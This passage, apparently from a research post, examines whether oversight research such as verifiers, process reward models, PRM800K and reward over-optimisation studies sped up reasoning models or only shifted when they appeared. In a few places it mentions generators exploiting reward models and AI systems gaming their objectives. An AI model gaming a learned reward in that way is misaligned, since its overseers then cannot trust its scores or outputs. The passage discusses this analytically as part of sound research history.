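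In the 2025 interview, Brown made a related argument that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that applying a reasoning method to GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing. The GSM8K generators had learned chain of thought from written solutions, and the method became widely known after a Google paper that Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project* dates to January 2022. If models had to reach some level first, the method's timing depended more on their ability than on anyone's reasons for wanting it.

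Games show the same clustering. Anthony and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's researchers had developed expert iteration independently. Anthony's team published its first version after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper appeared, so neither team could have taken the idea from the other's publication. In poker, Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2017 that a rival program, DeepStack, had used a similar technique following their study. Their 2018 paper, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, instead described DeepStack's technique as an independent development.

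Hindsight also makes such lists look tidier than the history was. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicts in *Why I strong-downvoted* that once a breakthrough works, people will dig up obscure earlier work and claim they knew it all along, and gives expert iteration and AlphaZero as an example. The example is only partly fair, because Anthony and colleagues' paper did precede the publication of AlphaGo Zero. The warning applies better to the table above, which includes work that resembles the verifier and leaves out everything researchers tried in those years and abandoned.

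The thirteen entries are not fully independent. OpenAI produced four of them. Leo Gao worked on the storytelling ranker, gave feedback on the GSM8K paper and later led the study of over-optimization. The strongest evidence of independence comes from papers by other organisations with no such link, above all *Generate & Rank* and the translation reranker.

When several teams are pursuing the same method, removing one may delay it only slightly. Suppose four teams work independently, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of four years. The expected wait for the first discovery is one year. With three teams it is 16 months, a delay of only four months. If only one team is trying, removing it leaves no one looking for the method until another team has a reason to start. The effect of oversight research therefore depends on how many others were working towards the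 same result, and that number differs greatly between a simple trick and an expensive dataset.

### The case that oversight research mattered

The best argument concerns step labels rather than best-of-N. Labelling 800,000 steps by hand takes money, patience and a reason to care where a solution goes wrong. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had such a reason, and DeepMind's paid raters to look for faulty reasoning behind correct answers. No other entry in the table involved anything comparable. A team that wanted only higher scores could have drawn more samples, trained a larger model or used the answer key more heavily, without hiring labellers.

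Researchers were still training PRMs on PRM800K years after OpenAI's study, and they used it as the standard for judging automatic labels. *Math-Shepherd*, which appeared seven months after the study, replaced human labels with sampled continuations and compared its approach with PRM800K. Later researchers knew from OpenAI's study that step labels were worth having, so their cheaper methods don't show that the expensive human labels were unnecessary.

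Research on over-optimisation is another plausible contribution. Translation researchers had noticed that heavier search could lower quality, and mostly responded by searching less. Researchers studying human preferences asked how the damage depends on optimisation pressure, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. People worried about AI systems gaming their objectives had the strongest reason to measure this, but the results are useful to any developer choosing N or deciding how long to train against a learned reward. DeepSeek's caution about learned rewards reflects the same problem, although the company could have learned about it from its own failures.

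Oversight research could have influenced the GSM8K verifier directly through shared staff. Half of the GSM8K paper's authors also worked on WebGPT, which used reward models much as the summarisation project had. While building the verifier, they therefore had experience of training a network to score text and of how it fails. If oversight research had not funded the reward models, the GSM8K team might have started later or chosen another method. The argument holds even if nobody on the GSM8K project was thinking about oversight, which is consistent with their paper making no safety case.

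### The case that it only moved dates

The opposing argument is that the basic method requires little. Reranking was decades old, and by 2021 any group with a language model and a set of questions with known answers could label samples automatically and train a classifier on them. One group outside OpenAI published a similar method a month before the GSM8K verifier. Codex and AlphaCode selected programs by running them, and self-consistency needed no judge. Without any oversight researchers, a maths verifier would probably still have appeared in 2021 or 2022.

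Step labels also look less important in light of later work. DeepSeek matched o1's score on a maths contest using rewards from rules and tests, after trying PRMs and giving them up. Lightman reported that a general training method beat his team's specialised systems. Brown argued in 2025 that scaffolding around a model, such as systems of repeated calls, tends to disappear as the model improves. On this view, verifiers were an unnecessary step on the way to reasoning models, and the important step was to train with reinforcement learning and let the model write for longer. Researchers' belief in that approach came at least partly from work on games.

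The weak point of this argument is that it relies on disclosures by companies that hide how they reward their models. DeepSeek's result does not show how OpenAI achieved its earlier one, and DeepSeek already knew from o1 that such a result was possible. DeepSeek also returned to a trained verifier when it moved to proofs. Oversight researchers expected learned judges to matter on tasks that people cannot easily check, and school maths was never a good test of that.

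Earlier discovery can also matter. If oversight researchers brought step labels forward by two years, other groups had two more years to learn that PRMs miss errors on hard problems and that generators can exploit them. That knowledge would be most useful to a developer before it trains a powerful model against a PRM.

### Evidence that could separate them

Internal records would be more informative than further interviews. Brown said in 2025 that when he joined OpenAI he read internal documents by Sutskever from 2021, 2022 and earlier, and that they set out a clear idea of what the company needed. A proposal for the 2021 verifier or for PRM800K would show what its backers expected to gain, and a budget would show whether the money came from a safety programme or capabilities work. If managers approved the labels because they expected higher maths scores, the argument that oversight motivated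 the work would be weaker, even if the published paper led with safety.

The reward used to train o1 matters almost as much. If it came from a descendant of the PRM, the labels directly influenced the first commercial reasoning model, but if it came from an answer key, they influenced o1 at most indirectly, through staff, tools or lessons about what failed. Even if o1 was trained with a learned judge, the judge may not have been necessary, and a training run without it would show whether it made a difference.

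Comparing organisations could help without requiring access to their internal files. If oversight research only affected when these methods appeared, laboratories with few safety staff should have developed them soon afterwards without relying on OpenAI's papers or data. *Generate & Rank* is an example of this for a reranker trained on right and wrong answers. For hand-made step labels, an equivalent example would be a team that collected them at scale without knowing of the OpenAI or DeepMind studies. Every large effort described so far came later and cited those studies or used their data. This fits the oversight case, but it would also have happened if OpenAI had simply been first.
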